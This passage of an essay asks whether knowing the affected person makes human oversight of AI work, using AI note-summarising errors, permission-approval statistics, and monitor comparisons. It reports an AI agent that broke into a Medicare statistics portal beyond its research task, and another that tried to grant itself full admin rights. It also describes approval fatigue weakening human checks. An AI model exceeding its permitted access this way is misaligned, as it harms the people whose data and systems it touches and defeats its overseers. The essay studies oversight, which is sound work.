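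Other faults, like the bias in Florida's welfare sanctions, appear only when someone compares many files. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* describes research in which AI summaries of case notes used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. The summaries were more likely to omit similar needs in women or describe them in milder terms.

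### How a false note misleads the next overseer

A healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the invitation to a summary by Annie, a tool that helps doctors' practices process incoming documents. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary left that out and recorded likely angina, type 2 diabetes and a list of medicines with doses. A staff member noticed the mistakes but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

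Even a reader who didn't know the patient could have suspected the summary was wrong, because it gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". But the invitation apparently relied on the diagnosis alone. When a diagnosis is copied from a document to a list of diabetic patients, the list leaves out the details that would have discredited it. The error was discovered when a nurse asked the man about his diabetes and he said he didn't have it.

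False notes can also undermine a human check on a different AI. Suppose a risk model reads the note about suicidal ideation and gives the family a high score. A caseworker checks the score against the file, finds the same note, and concludes that the score is justified. She has done what defenders of case knowledge ask, but she and the model relied on the same note, so their agreement doesn't support the score.

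The risk grows with the length of the file. At the California rate, a file of 20 uncorrected drafts would have about a 66 percent chance of containing at least one potentially serious error, if errors occur independently. If the people who were present corrected nine out of ten such errors, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. A later overseer's knowledge of the case therefore depends heavily on how well those people checked the drafts.

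Patients can catch some of what professionals miss. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes a test result that read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The AI scribe left out "null", and the patient was told they had the damage. Healthwatch heard from several patients who had noticed errors their clinicians had missed, though one of these patients was a healthcare professional. A patient who knows whether he has ever been diagnosed with diabetes may still not know what his scan showed, and a child in care may not read her file until she is an adult.

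Bruff suggests making AI use easier to identify in records so that courts and other decision-makers can take it into account. Keeping the recordings would go further, because later readers could listen to any passage they doubted. But it would also mean storing the most private conversations of people who may already dislike being recorded. Some social workers told the researchers that the device made some children uneasy because it reminded them of police interviews.

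### The Medicare portal

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages. In June 2026, an agent belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

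OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the statistics service of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records".

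A family doctor who had known her patients for 30 years could not have detected any of this, because the agent had made no decision about them and nothing in their diagnoses, payments or letters had changed. If the agent had taken patients' records, knowing the patients still wouldn't have revealed the leak. It would have helped in judging the harm, because a leaked address matters far more to a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband than to most patients.

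The agent's task was to research spending, and trying to get into non-public data at the institute already went beyond any ordinary reading of that task. An overseer who knew what the agent was allowed to do could have stopped it at that point, before it reached Medicare, but only if she was watching at the time or had software to alert her. A general understanding of AI's weaknesses would not have been enough, since OpenAI presumably knew that this agent lacked the usual safeguards.

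OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Checking a billion runs at one second each would take a person more than 30 years, so people can look only at the few that software selects. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for tips from the public, and staff first saw the message about a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the prime minister told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the slow disclosure.

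This is a modest counterexample to the general claim that case knowledge is necessary. OpenAI's reviewers found the fault and gave the agency what it needed to start closing the security hole, without knowing anything about any patient. They reduced the risk of another break-in but did nothing to prevent this one. They also depended on Services Australia's staff, who had to test their own server to confirm the problem and who drew on knowledge of the portal, not of the patients or the AI.

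People who think oversight depends on knowing the person can reasonably reply that they meant decisions about individuals, and the agent wasn't making any. That narrower claim holds, but it leaves out a growing share of what AI systems do, because an agent looking for spending figures can affect millions of people nobody asked it to consider.

### Users who oversee their own agents

People who use an agent for their own work are both overseers and affected persons. They know what they want and which files they must not lose, so if case knowledge were enough, they should oversee the agent well.

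The best figures come from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and concern its programming agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed.

One explanation is that users can compare a plan with what they want, but to judge a command they must know what it will do to the computer. Their knowledge of the case would then help with plans but be of little use with commands. The figures don't prove this, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval, and rejecting a plan may just be a way of refining it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts more weight on "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying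 attention.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The company then ran the same commands through a separate program that automatically blocks risky actions.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
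| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89 percent. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automatic check alone. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was promoting the automatic check, and the experiment favored it in one respect. Every command in the comparison was dangerous, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The results show how many dangerous commands each side caught, but not how often either would wrongly block a safe one. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little case knowledge and nothing to lose. Someone whose own thesis was on the disk might have read more carefully.

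Data from real use partly fill that gap. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent among those that used the automatic check. Users had chosen their mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. Still, people who knew their own projects allowed seriously harmful actions, which counts against the claim that such knowledge is sufficient.

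In an incident inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check stopped it. The user knew better than anyone what she had asked for, but to catch the mistake herself, she would have needed to know what powers that role carried.

Practice may teach users when to step in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study, which found that experienced users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupted it more. The interruption rate rose from 5 percent to about 9 percent, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the study. But users who no longer approve each action can object only by interrupting, so the rate could rise without any gain in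 skill.

### An assistant with the whole history

An assistant could come to know most of what its user knows. One that had read ten years of a claimant's messages and bank statements would know that the unusual deposit was a loan from her sister. The professor's assistant would have seen the letter about his broken leg. The case for human oversight has relied heavily on the AI lacking such facts, so it matters how much of that case would remain if the AI had them.

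People may have little advantage over AI even now when the facts are written down. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and found 11 inaccuracies in those by an AI and 12 in those by other clinicians. One AI summary said that a doctor had raised a diabetes dose because the illness was getting worse, when in fact the patient had tolerated the lower dose well. The rater found this error by reading the record, which any careful reader with medical training could have done without knowing the patient.

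An assistant that can read everything written about a person still misses what nobody writes down, such as that a boy who always ran to the door now stays in his room. It also reads the false entries. An assistant with the London man's whole record would have read the false entry that he was diabetic.

Having the facts about a person is separate from being able to judge which ones matter. In the hospital trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, one doctor complained that the tool had emphasised the more minor problems from a consultation about several, even though it had captured everything the doctor heard. A longer history gives a model more facts to choose from, so it also has more chances to choose the wrong ones.

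People choose badly too, as the bail judges did when they gave weight to out-of-state addresses. Where there is an outcome to predict, researchers can test whether the person or the model chooses better. The answer may change as models improve or as people get worse. A review described in the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* warns that AI scribes may deprive clinicians of chances to learn clinical reasoning.

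Some questions about what matters to a user have no answer until the user gives one. Suppose an assistant books its user a flight home for Christmas because she has flown home every Christmas for ten years. This year, though, she was wondering whether to stay away. Reading more of her messages would not have told the assistant what she wanted, because she hadn't decided yet, so it should have asked her. Her advantage as overseer comes from her right to decide, and she would keep it even if the assistant could predict her choices better than she could.

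Decisions about other people differ because someone has to answer to those affected. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) asked carers in England to judge an imagined assessment of someone's care needs. Some read that the social worker took notes by hand, some that an AI tool took them and the social worker checked the summary, and some that the tool took them, with no mention of a check. Meers told the CELCIS webinar that ratings dropped on almost every measure when no check was mentioned. With a check, participants thought the process was more transparent than handwritten notes but were less likely to feel that it treated the person as a person.

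The experiment shows that people want somebody to check the record, but not that checking makes it more accurate. A council could satisfy them with a two-minute skim. To be answerable in any useful sense, the social worker has to be able to explain the note to the family and correct it, so she has to have read all of it. Bruff says it is unclear who would be accountable if an AI error led to a wrong decision about someone's care. It could be the social worker, or responsibility could extend as far as the company that built the model. Giving the model more of the family's history would not settle who is accountable.

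An AI personal assistant's actions may affect people other than its user. If a woman's assistant forwards a message about her brother's illness to her employer, her brother is the affected person, and he will expect an explanation from her. She may know him better than anyone does and still not have known that the assistant could send the message.
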